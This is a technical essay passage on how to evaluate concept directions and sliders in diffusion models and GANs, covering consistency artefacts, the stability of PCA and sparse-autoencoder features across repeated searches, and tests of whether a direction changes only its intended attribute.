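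Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Determinism of Randomness*. They compute how a model's first noise estimate changes when it receives the prompt, and push the starting noise in that direction. They compared this push with random ones on 48 combinations of prompt and seed, using the image generator FLUX. It nearly always moved the CLIP embedding further. Its effect on how well the image matched the prompt was among the two largest changes, up or down, in 85 per cent of cases, but among the two largest improvements in only 44 per cent. In roughly two cases out of five, then, the push must have made the match worse by an unusually large amount. This doesn't show in the mean rank for improvement, which was 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is the middle of the random pushes.

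This was a diagnostic test, and the full method does better, with a higher CLIP score for 65 per cent of 200 prompts. The push also differs from a slider because the model recomputes it for each image. Still, it is a clear example of an intervention with a reliable size but an unreliable direction.

### Agreement that comes from an artefact

A high score can also come from something other than the concept. Suppose every edit adds the same increase in colour saturation, $a$, to a concept change $c_k$ that is random from image to image. If $a$ and the $c_k$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the effects on two images is

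$$\frac{(a + c_1)\cdot(a + c_2)}{\|a + c_1\|\,\|a + c_2\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

This slider has no stable concept, yet its consistency is 0.5, far above what random vectors would give. If the saturation shift is $r$ times as long as the concept change, the cosine is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, so doubling the shift raises the consistency to 0.8.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, edit the noisy image partway through generation and find that the remaining denoising steps amplify the change. Their edits came out heavily oversaturated, an artefact they corrected by rescaling the contrast of the predicted image.

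A consistency test should check whether a slider's effects on different images resemble each other more than they resemble the effects of other sliders. If all the sliders add the same saturation, the effect of slider 1 on one image will also resemble the effect of slider 2 on another.

| Concept change | Saturation shift | Cosine within a slider | Cosine between sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Same for all sliders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
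| Stable | Same for all sliders | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stable | None | 1 | 0 |
| Random | Different for each slider | 0.5 | 0 |

The gap between the two columns reveals the problem with the first slider but not the last, which has its own colour cast. Finding that problem requires looking at what changed in the image.

Sliders should be compared on images from different seeds. Two effects measured on the same image both subtract the embedding of that image, and this alone can make them similar. For example, suppose two broken sliders each replace the picture with something unrelated. If $o$ is the embedding of the original and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are those of the two replacements, all of length 1 and at right angles, the effects are $e_1 - o$ and $e_2 - o$. Their dot product is $o \cdot o = 1$ and each has length $\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine is 0.5 even though the replacements are unrelated. With two different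 originals whose embeddings are also at right angles to each other and to the replacements, the cosine would be 0.

*SHIFT* (2026) gives figures for both baselines, although it compares directions in a model's activations rather than effects on images. It takes a direction for nudity from each of two versions of Flux. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over 19 blocks of the network, is 0.71. For random vectors, the cosine is 0 with a spread of 0.018, but a direction for a different concept scores 0.25. The nudity directions do agree, and 0.25 is the better baseline for judging how much, because the directions contain a component in the first and last of the 19 blocks that is not specific to any concept.

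A direction can also produce consistent edits that miss the intended concept, even without any artefact. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to steer a model towards the kuvasz, a large white breed of dog. The simplest direction is the average activation for the breed minus the average for all images. It repeatedly produced dogs standing in profile, but a classifier recognised only 6.2 per cent of them as kuvaszok. A direction from a more elaborate method reached 30.5 per cent, with more varied poses. A measure that rewarded similar results would have scored the worse direction higher. This example covers one breed and relies on a visual judgement of the poses, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

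### Consistent but entangled, inconsistent but correct

A direction that mixes several concepts can still be perfectly consistent, as long as it mixes them in the same proportions every time. For example, a slider that adds glasses every time it ages a face has a $C$ of 1, even though it doesn't control age alone.

Ekin and Gandelsman show how easily such a direction arises. They build an age direction by subtracting the text embeddings of prompts about young people from those of prompts about old people. When the prompts pair "a young woman" with "an old man", the direction changes gender along with age. Pairing "a young person" with "an old person", and using only the embeddings of the words "young" and "old", gives a cleaner edit. Both directions are fixed vectors added to the prompt in the same way, so there is no reason to expect the biased one to be less consistent, and a strong stereotype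 in the training data might make it more consistent.

A slider can work as intended and still have low consistency across prompts. Making a dog older might give it a grey muzzle, while making a car older might give it round headlights and rust. Suppose each effect has a shared part of length 1, which captures "older" in general, and a part of length 2 that is specific to dogs or to cars. If the shared part and the two specific parts are all orthogonal, the cosine between the two effects is $1/5 = 0.2$, even though both the dog and the car look older.

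One way to set a fair standard for a slider is to measure how consistent the equivalent text edit is. For a slider named "old", this means generating "an old dog" and "a dog" from the same seeds, doing the same for cars, and computing the cosine between the two differences. If that cosine is only 0.25, a slider that scores 0.2 is about as consistent as the encoder allows. Consistency across seeds within one prompt deserves a stricter standard, because grey muzzles should look much the same from one dog to the next.

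Some prompts don't suit the concept being tested. *VIBE* (2026) used Concept Sliders to produce training examples for an image editor, and one slider performed so poorly on average that *VIBE* limited its prompts to scenes that suited it, such as forests. For a muscularity slider, the prompts specified a man "of medium build", since a man who is already muscular can't change much. Generated pairs also had to preserve apparent gender and, except for the age slider, keep the change in apparent age within three years. These precautions are sensible for building a data set, but they mean that the finished examples can't be used to estimate how often the sliders failed.

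### Directions that belong to a single image

When people began searching diffusion models for directions, they didn't know whether one fixed direction could work for every image. The two 2023 studies by Park, Kwon and their co-workers (not the group behind the causal inner product) start with directions that are each specific to one image.

Their method asks which small changes to a noisy image $x_t$ have the largest effect on $h$, the denoiser's activations in h-space. The Jacobian $J$, a matrix of derivatives, describes how $h$ responds to any small change in $x_t$. Its singular value decomposition gives pairs of unit vectors:

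$$J v_i = \lambda_i u_i$$

Moving the image along $v_i$ moves the activations along $u_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the response. The vectors with the largest $\lambda_i$ are the local directions. Each new image has its own Jacobian and therefore its own set of directions, which somebody would have to inspect and label again.

Park and colleagues checked whether different images have similar local directions. They took 100 noisy images at the very start of generation and matched each direction of one image with the most similar direction of another. The strongest directions matched best, and more closely than random vectors did. The comparison with random vectors is necessary because the most similar of about 25 candidates will look fairly similar by chance. The researchers then averaged the matching directions into global ones, which produced the same change, such as rotation,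 age or furriness, on different faces or dogs.

The global directions were harder to define later in generation, when an image has many moderately strong directions rather than a few dominant ones. In Stable Diffusion, which takes a text prompt, each prompt needed its own set. For example, one direction zoomed out on every image for its prompt. A direction shared between images could still change more than one attribute, as when a direction for long hair also turned men into women.

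In the second study, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, compared whole sets of local directions rather than single ones. Each set spans a subspace of the activations, and the distance between two subspaces is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \theta_k^2}$$

where the $\theta_k$ are the angles between them, so that $D$ is zero when the subspaces coincide. Across 15 images, the subspaces were most alike at the start of generation and drifted apart as the images took shape. This mattered in practice. A direction copied from one image to another at the first step gave the same edit, but copying at a later step, with 60 per cent of the timesteps still to go, often did not.

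Using 50 captions from COCO, Park and colleagues found that prompts with similar CLIP embeddings produced similar subspaces, especially early in generation. Unlike the distance between seeds, the distance between the subspaces for different prompts was large for roughly the first third of generation and then shrank. If effects on finished images follow the same pattern, the effect of a slider that acts late should vary less with the prompt and more with the seed than the effect of one that acts early.

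Rotating the directions within a set doesn't change the subspace distance, just as it doesn't change ELROND's scores for simple shapes. Two images could therefore have identical subspaces even if the first direction means "older" on one and "older with glasses" on the other. The first study's matching of individual directions is better evidence of whether a direction keeps the same meaning.

ELROND also begins with one vector per image. Skierś and colleagues use 10,000 images for each concept, then reduce the vectors to a shared set of directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder. Each direction acts on a single word of the prompt, so a user can apply different directions to two subjects in the same picture.

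### Changes over the course of denoising

More recent measurements confirm that the timestep matters. Yan and colleagues compared the direction of their push at different noise levels, where 1,000 is pure noise and 900 is the level they normally use:

| Timestep | Cosine with the direction at 900 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 950 | 0.46 |
| 850 | 0.22 |
| 800 | 0.10 |

All of these are above the random baseline of about zero, but the direction at timestep 800 has little in common with the one at 900. Small changes of wording mattered much less, with a mean cosine of 0.72 between variants of the same prompt at timestep 900. In *SHIFT*, too, directions for the same concept vary between denoising steps. Even when only steps up to $\tau = 1$ were compared, the lowest cosine for any concept and block was 0.26.

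These figures describe vectors inside the model. A method that adds one fixed vector at every step can't adjust to this drift. A LoRA slider is less affected because the same change to the weights can alter the activations differently at each step. Both methods should be judged by the finished images, whose effect vectors include the effects of every step.

### The evidence for SliderSpace

Gandikota and colleagues argue that SliderSpace's training loss enforces consistency. This argument has some merit, because the loss compares every effect of slider $i$ with the same component $v_i$ across seeds and timesteps, which pushes the effects towards one direction. If each effect had a cosine of 0.9 with the target and they deviated from it in unrelated ways, the cosine between two effects would be $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If two effects deviated from the target in opposite ways, which is the worst case,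 the cosine between them would be $2 \times 0.9^2 - 1 = 0.62$.

Training minimises an average loss, which can hide failures. An average loss of 0.2 could mean that every effect has a cosine of 0.8 with its target, or that 80 per cent of effects align perfectly with it and 20 per cent are at right angles to it. Anyone with the trained sliders could tell these cases apart by recording the loss for each seed instead of only the mean.

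The claim about enforcement also covers seeds and timesteps but omits prompts, which the original requirement includes. A slider for "monster" trains on images of monsters, and the loss does not measure its effect on images of castles. The general-purpose sliders for SDXL-DMD are an exception because their training images came from 8,000 varied COCO captions elaborated by a language model.

The art-style test did vary the prompt, using the same sliders on landscapes with buildings and portraits of characters. The good FID score suggests that the sliders changed the style in both settings, but it isn't evidence that a given slider produced the same style in both.

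The direct evidence on prompts comes from a single figure. Gandikota and colleagues took seven of their FaceNet sliders for "person", including ones labelled "Hoodie" and "Innocent Eyes", and applied them to images of police, athletes and dogs. They describe the transfer to dogs as surprisingly good. They don't report a score or failure rate, or explain how they chose the seven sliders.

Successful transfer to police officers and athletes is a modest result because they are still people. Transfer to dogs is a harder test, but FaceNet can't reliably measure it because it was trained to distinguish human faces, and its embeddings of dogs may mean little. CLIP or DINOv2 would measure this transfer better, even though neither supplied the training targets. Testing the seven sliders on four prompts, with 50 seeds per prompt, would require 200 original images and 1,400 edited ones.

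A few successful pictures are weak evidence, even if nobody selected them. If a slider fails on one image in five, and each of four prompts gets one image from a random seed, all four images will succeed 41 per cent of the time.

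## Whether a repeated search finds the same directions

A slider that changes every image in the same way may still not be found when the search is repeated. To measure rediscovery, researchers therefore have to run the search again from scratch with a new discovery seed.

Repeating the search for SliderSpace means generating another 5,000 images, running PCA on them, and training new adapters from new initial weights. Retraining the adapters towards the old components would take less compute, but it would only test the training step, because both runs would have the same targets.

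### Matching two sets of directions

The numbering of discovered directions is arbitrary, so slider 3 from one run may correspond to slider 17 from the next. To match them, one computes the cosine between every direction in the first set and every direction in the second. For sliders, the cosines should compare average effect vectors, because adapters with different weights can make the same edit. For example, doubling an adapter's $B$ and halving its $A$ leaves their product unchanged.

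Suppose each run returns two directions, with these cosines:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| $a_2$ | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Taking the highest cosine first pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a total of 1.54. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 1.87. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ with the highest total,

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

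where $C$ is the table of cosines. It does so without trying every assignment, of which there are about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ for 32 directions.

A simpler method matches each direction from the first run with its nearest neighbour in the second and allows repeats. This can hide a difference between the runs. If the first run returns two age sliders and the second returns one for age and one for glasses, both age sliders match the second run's age slider well, and the result doesn't show that the first run missed glasses.

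The rediscovery rate is the share of matched pairs with a cosine above some threshold, often 0.7. This threshold is lenient because if the age and glasses directions are perpendicular, an equal mixture of the two has a cosine of 0.71 with age alone and would count as a rediscovery of the age direction. For PCA components, the right measure is the absolute value of the cosine, because their sign is arbitrary and a repeated search may return the same component reversed.

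Because matching selects pairs with high cosines, even two unrelated sets of directions score above zero. Among 32 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has an average cosine of about 0.07 with it. If the edits spread over only 20 dimensions, that average rises to about 0.45, so a match of 0.4 could easily be accidental. Matching the sliders to random adapters, as well as to the second run, would give a fair baseline.

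### How far PCA's axes move

PCA returns the same components, apart from their signs, each time it is run on the same embeddings. A new discovery seed changes the images, which shifts the components by an amount that depends mainly on the gaps between their variances.

Consider two components with true variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and let $x$ and $y$ be an image's coordinates along them. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are Gaussian and uncorrelated. In a sample of $m$ independent images, the average of $xy$ will still differ slightly from zero. Call this average $e$. It has a mean of zero and a variance of $\lambda_1\lambda_2/m$. Ignoring the smaller effect of errors in the variances themselves, PCA receives the covariance matrix

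$$\begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 & e \\ e & \lambda_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The axes of this matrix lie at an angle $\theta$ to the true ones, where $\tan 2\theta = 2e/(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)$. For small angles, $\theta$ is about $e/(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2}{m(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

The square root of this is the typical error, in radians. Converted to degrees, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, it is:

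| $\lambda_2$ | 5,000 images | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1° | 0.1° |
| 0.80 | 4° | 0.3° |
| 0.95 | 16° | 1° |
| 0.99 | too large for the formula | 6° |

If the first component is age and the second is glasses, an error of 16 degrees adds 0.28 units of glasses to the age slider's target for every unit of age. Two runs have separate errors, so their age components would typically be about 22 degrees apart. Most components also have a neighbour on each side, which increases the error. With variances of 1.05, 1.00 and 0.95, the middle component's typical error is about 23 degrees.

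When two components have nearly equal variances, PCA returns an arbitrary rotation of their axes within the plane they span. This problem is worst among low-ranked components, whose variances tend to be small and close together. GANSpace's million samples could separate components that SliderSpace's 5,000 images would leave mixed.

The plane spanned by the first two components may be stable even if the components rotate within it. Suppose the first three components have variances of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.30. The first two can rotate by 16 degrees within their plane, but the plane tilts towards the third by less than one degree. A search that keeps 32 components may lose this stability at the cut-off. If the 32nd and 33rd components have similar variances, a direction can disappear from the next run just because it dropped one place in the ranking.

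Counting every timestep as a separate image would make the axes seem more reliable than they are. For a four-step model, setting $m$ to the 20,000 embeddings instead of the 5,000 images would halve the calculated error. But the four predictions for each image show the same picture at different stages. If each coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 between any two stages, the products $xy$ have a correlation of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the 20,000 embeddings are worth only

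$$\frac{20{,}000}{1 + 3 \times 0.81} \approx 5{,}800$$

independent images. Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian either, and if extreme values are common, the axes will move more than the formula predicts. The simplest check is to split the images in half, run PCA on each half, and match the components. This requires no new images and no training, though the halves will agree less well than two full samples would.

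### Sparse autoencoders

PCA is only one way to break a model's activations into directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector $h$ as a sum of learned directions $f_k$, called features:

$$h \approx \sum_k s_k f_k$$

An encoder computes the coefficients $s_k$, most of which are zero for any one input, and a decoder stores the directions. There are usually more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

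Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, using 1.5 million prompts. They chose four of the blocks through which the prompt influences the image, and their best autoencoders had 5,120 features per block. Adding a feature's direction to the activations in one part of the picture changes that part, so the feature can serve as a concept direction. They also found that the features active at successive denoising steps overlap strongly for most of the process, which is another reason not to treat timesteps as independent samples.

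Sparsity can distinguish between axes when variance cannot. Suppose the people in a set of portraits are either old or wearing glasses, but rarely both. With one direction for each attribute, most portraits need a single non-zero coefficient, whereas rotated directions would need two. A preference for fewer non-zero coefficients therefore favors the unrotated directions, and the impossibility theorem allows for this kind of built-in preference. Even with this preference, sparse autoencoders can return different features on each run, because their training can end in many different solutions depending on the initial weights, a source of randomness that PCA doesn't have.

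### How many features come back

Most tests of this kind use language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They matched the features in each pair twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

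On the small language model Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of how well the description predicted the feature's activity. Its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, so one search can evidently miss concepts that another finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

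Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature returns when training is repeated. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52 per cent of features returned in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent returned in at most 5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder directions to match. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens of text.

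Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features, to account for those features being active less often.

They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hardly any features were stable across runs, yet automated descriptions of them could still score well. SliderSpace's labels also come from a language model, and a plausible label is weak evidence that another search would find the same slider, so it is worth repeating the search even when every slider has one.

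The number of features in a set affects what share of them a repeated search finds again. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger sets. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights and raised the share of matching features on Pythia-70M from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But in the run they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features in use, and the percentages count only features in use. They suspect that much of the improvement comes from having fewer features, though they did not train an ordinary autoencoder of that size to check. Likewise, a search for ten sliders may be more repeatable than a search for 64, so a rediscovery rate is hard to interpret without the number of directions.

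### Agreement that was there from the start

Two runs can also find the same directions because they started from the same ones. Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal sparse autoencoders in 2025 as a more stable alternative. These build each feature from the centres of clusters in the data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run used the same cluster centres as its initial decoder directions, so the distance between two runs was zero before training began.

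They tested this explanation on DINOv2, using images of rabbits, and on Pythia-160m. The distance in this table is one minus the average cosine after Hungarian matching, so lower values mean closer agreement:

| Autoencoder | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When runs shared the same starting point, the ordinary autoencoder found more consistent directions across runs than the archetypal one did. In a separate test on Pythia, each run of both autoencoders started from different random directions. After 50 million tokens, the nearest-neighbour distance between runs was about 0.17 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.35 for the archetypal one.

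This is strong evidence that the shared start explains the reported stability. It is weaker evidence that the archetypal method makes runs less alike in general, because Brzozowski and Chung used only one class of images, one layer of one language model, and one choice of settings. They also propose a rival remedy in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), where constraining each feature's encoder direction to agree with its decoder direction brought separate runs closer together.

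A similar problem may affect the result of Balagansky and colleagues, who matched features between neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 2. The team that trained the autoencoders used in that work told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder had started from the same random seed.

Cosines can also be high because all the vectors share a large average component. The mean cosine between different DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.298, and it fell to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. A side effect common to all sliders would similarly raise the cosines between runs, and comparing matched pairs with mismatched ones would reveal this.

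### Whether matching directions do the same thing

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These are not image generators, but the test would suit sliders well. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer of the encoder and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Removing the matching feature from another run gave a second change, $\delta'$. The pair passed if

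$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over the test images. If the two changes always have the same length and a cosine of $c$, the left-hand side is $2 - 2c$, so they pass only when $c$ is at least 0.875. An equal mixture of age and glasses would fail as a match for age.

| Encoder and layer | Features | Cosines above 0.7 | Same effect when removed |
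|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second autoencoder kept random decoder directions, so the successes are very unlikely to be due to chance. In these three settings, every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. But cosines that high didn't guarantee the same effect. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that had them failed. Two features can point in nearly the same direction but be active on different parts of an image.

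The number of features seems to matter here too. At layer 11 of DINOv2, about 41 per cent of pairs passed with 6,144 features, compared with 70 per cent with 3,072. Li used the 6,144-feature setting to develop the test.

For sliders, the equivalent test is to apply each slider and its match from the second run to the same noise seeds and compare how they change the image embedding. The two sliders would need strengths that produce edits of similar size, because SliderSpace's loss doesn't control how far a slider moves an image.

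### What an unstable direction may mean

A direction that a repeated search doesn't find again may be an accident of one run, or it may be one of several equally good descriptions of something real. For example, one axis from red to green and another from blue to yellow can describe the colour of a car's paint, but another pair of axes through the same colours would describe it just as well. Two searches could therefore return different pairs that are both correct.

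Gerasimov and colleagues show how this could happen using 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in all directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained separately recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each feature they learned for the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. In GPT-2, the main axes of one run's unstable features also accounted for a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own axes did.

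But the subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The unstable features occupy 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, by a measure of effective rank. A random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions contains, on average, 60 per cent of the squared length of any vector, so some of the agreement between runs would arise by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature has this explanation.

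In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on networks that solve physics equations. After Hungarian matching, the average cosine between runs was only 0.33 to 0.37. They are too quick to interpret this as evidence that the runs found different but equally valid descriptions. Each autoencoder had 512 features in 128 dimensions, and the nearest of 512 random directions to any given feature would have a cosine of about 0.26 with it. Agreement this weak doesn't show whether the descriptions are equally valid or mostly arbitrary. The researchers have separate evidence that some features track physical quantities, but that doesn't establish that all the descriptions are equally good.

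A search that finds the same subspace but different axes on each run is still useful to someone using sliders. Suppose the first run returns one slider that changes only age and another that changes only glasses, and the second run returns the same pair rotated by 30 degrees. If the sliders' effects add, the user can still age a face without adding glasses by setting the second run's first slider to 0.87 and its second to −0.5. But the user has to find this combination themselves, because the search doesn't supply it.

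Running several searches also lets researchers select the directions that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that recurred most often to start a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The same approach could give a more dependable set of sliders, although it would discard any rare concept that only one search found.

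Directions that a search finds every time can still mix concepts. In the example of glasses and age, whose directions have a cosine of 0.4 in CLIP's space, PCA finds two mixtures with variances of 1.4 and 0.6. With 5,000 images, their axes are typically off by just under one degree, so almost every search would find them.

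## Whether a direction changes its own attribute and nothing else

A direction can pass the tests of orthogonality, consistency and rediscovery and still add glasses whenever it ages a face. Detecting this requires examining the edited images. The weakest tests of this kind only check whether a network can tell the directions apart. Stricter tests measure a list of attributes before and after each edit.

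### Guessing the direction from the images

The reconstructor that Voynov and Babenko train in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* also serves as a test. The first of its two images comes from a random latent code $z$ and the second from $z + \varepsilon a_k$, where $a_k$ is the $k$th direction and the strength $\varepsilon$ lies between −6 and 6. Besides the direction, it has to guess the strength, and the training loss is

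$$L = L_{\text{cl}}(k, \hat k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|$$

where $L_{\text{cl}}$ is small when the reconstructor gives the right direction a high probability.

Reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA) is the share of the reconstructor's guesses that are correct. As baselines, Voynov and Babenko trained only the reconstructor on fixed directions, using either random directions or the coordinate axes of the latent space.

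| Training images of the GAN | Number of directions | Random | Coordinate axes | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity portraits | 200 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 120 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Random guessing would score below 0.02 in every row. The discovered directions always score highest, but the random ones also do well. On anime faces, the reconstructor classified 128 random directions correctly 85 per cent of the time, although human judges accepted almost none of them as a single clear change.

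High accuracy therefore shows that the directions have different effects, but not that each direction changes only one concept. Suppose the reconstructor can estimate the changes in age and in glasses, with the same small random error in each. Its best possible accuracy on two equally strong directions then depends only on the distance between their effects, written here as (change in age, change in glasses). After scaling to length 1, the mixed effects (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1) are 1.41 apart, the same distance as the clean effects (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearly clean effects (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are only 1.27 apart, so the reconstructor would do worse on them than on the mixed pair.

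An inconsistent direction can pass too. If one direction ages men and puts hats on women, and no other direction does either, the reconstructor can learn to recognise it. Some useless directions are especially easy to recognise. When Voynov and Babenko dropped the second term of the loss, some directions turned every image into the same picture, yet the reconstructor's accuracy on handwritten digits was still 0.88.

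RCA also depends on the number of directions. For the ImageNet model, it fell from 0.99 with 15 directions to 0.85 with 120, even though the judges found a larger share of the 120 interpretable. Voynov and Babenko suggest that with few directions, guessing which one was applied is too easy to make the directions distinct. RCA scores are therefore only comparable between sets of the same size.

The overall score can also hide duplicates. If 32 sliders include one identical pair and the reconstructor recognises all the others perfectly, it is still right 31 times out of 32, or 97 per cent of the time. A table of how often it confuses each pair of sliders would expose the duplicates. For SliderSpace, one would freeze the finished sliders, train a new reconstructor on their edits, and test it on new noise seeds. The new reconstructor might still rely on faint traces in the texture that people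 can't see.

Voynov and Babenko also tried a measure that needs neither labels nor judges, called direction variation naturalness. They push generated images both ways along a direction and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This classifier sorts real photographs into two groups, and a second classifier learns from those photographs alone. If the second classifier can sort the generated images correctly, the direction corresponds to a difference that also exists among real images. The measure would expose a direction that changes images in a way that real photographs don't vary. It would probably miss a direction that mixes age and glasses, because older people in real photographs also wear glasses more often.

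### Training directions to be distinct

Other methods build distinctness into the search without a reconstructor. Yüksel and colleagues use a contrastive loss in LatentCLR. Let $f_i^k$ be the change in the GAN's internal features when direction $k$ edits image $i$. The loss for that edit is

$$\ell_i^k = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp\bigl(\cos(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq k} \exp\bigl(\cos(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau\bigr)}$$

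The loss rewards both consistency and distinctness, because the numerator is large when direction $k$ has similar effects on different images and the denominator is small when other directions have effects different from those of $k$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much more a high cosine counts than a low one.

*NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) applies the same idea to Stable Diffusion. It replaces the GAN's features with the change in the model's noise estimate, and learns up to 100 directions from about 100 unlabelled images.

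Both losses depend only on cosines, so rotating the age and glasses directions together leaves the losses unchanged. As written, they also favour pairs of opposite directions, because a cosine of −1 makes the denominator smaller than a cosine of 0 does. One direction could then make faces older and another make them younger, so having both would add little.

Training for distinctness doesn't reliably prevent duplicates either. Yüksel and colleagues report that asking for too many directions produces repeats, and they show three directions that all change the smile. The three NoiseCLR directions that each seemed to add a green tie also came from a search trained for distinctness. Evidently, directions can differ in a network's features and still change what a person would call the same concept.

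### Scoring attributes before and after an edit

Re-scoring measures a named attribute, such as smiling, directly by running a classifier for it on a set of images before and after an edit and recording the change in the average score. Yüksel and colleagues did this for three attributes on StyleGAN2 portraits, using 500 images per attribute. They compared LatentCLR with GANSpace and with SeFa, which computes its directions from the generator's weights. The table gives the average score after moving the images both ways along each direction.

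| Attribute | Score before editing | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 0.11 to 0.99 |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Lipstick | 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.66 |

All three methods can change all three attributes. LatentCLR has the widest span for age and lipstick, and GANSpace has the widest for smiling. But Yüksel and colleagues acknowledge that edit strengths are not comparable between methods. GANSpace and SeFa used their own default settings, so a wider span may only reflect stronger edits.

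The larger problem is that the table gives each direction's score only for its own attribute, which is one entry from each row of the response matrix. A smile direction that also added lipstick would score as well as one that changed only the smile.

Dalva and Yanardag picked five of their face directions and used CLIP as a classifier to measure how each one changed the scores for all five labels. The ratio in the last column is the size of the intended change divided by the size of the largest unintended change.

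| Edit | Change in its own score | Largest side effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mustache" | +48.9 | −13.2 on "Child" | 3.7 |
| "Asian" | +27.5 | −10.5 on "Indian" | 2.6 |
| "Indian" | +29.8 | +16.1 on "Asian" | 1.9 |
| "Lipstick" | +11.0 | −8.9 on "Indian" | 1.2 |
| "Child" | +32.8 | −37.7 on "Indian" | 0.9 |

The "Child" edit changed the score for "Indian" more than the score for "Child", which Dalva and Yanardag attribute to biases in Stable Diffusion. The "Indian" edit's effect on the "Asian" score is less worrying, since Indian people are also Asian.

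However, part of the "Child" result may come from the classifier. The average "Indian" score fell by 37.7 percentage points, so it must have started at 37.7 per cent or higher. Unless many of the people in the test portraits were Indian, CLIP was giving the label to many people who weren't.

Classifiers also learn correlations from their training data. Suppose 40 per cent of the older people and 10 per cent of the younger people in a classifier's training photographs wear glasses. If a portrait is too blurred around the eyes to show whether the person wears glasses, a well-calibrated classifier will give about 0.4 for an old face and 0.1 for a young one. A slider that changes only age would then appear to change the glasses score by 0.3 as a side effect. Checking about a hundred edited images by hand would show how often this happens.

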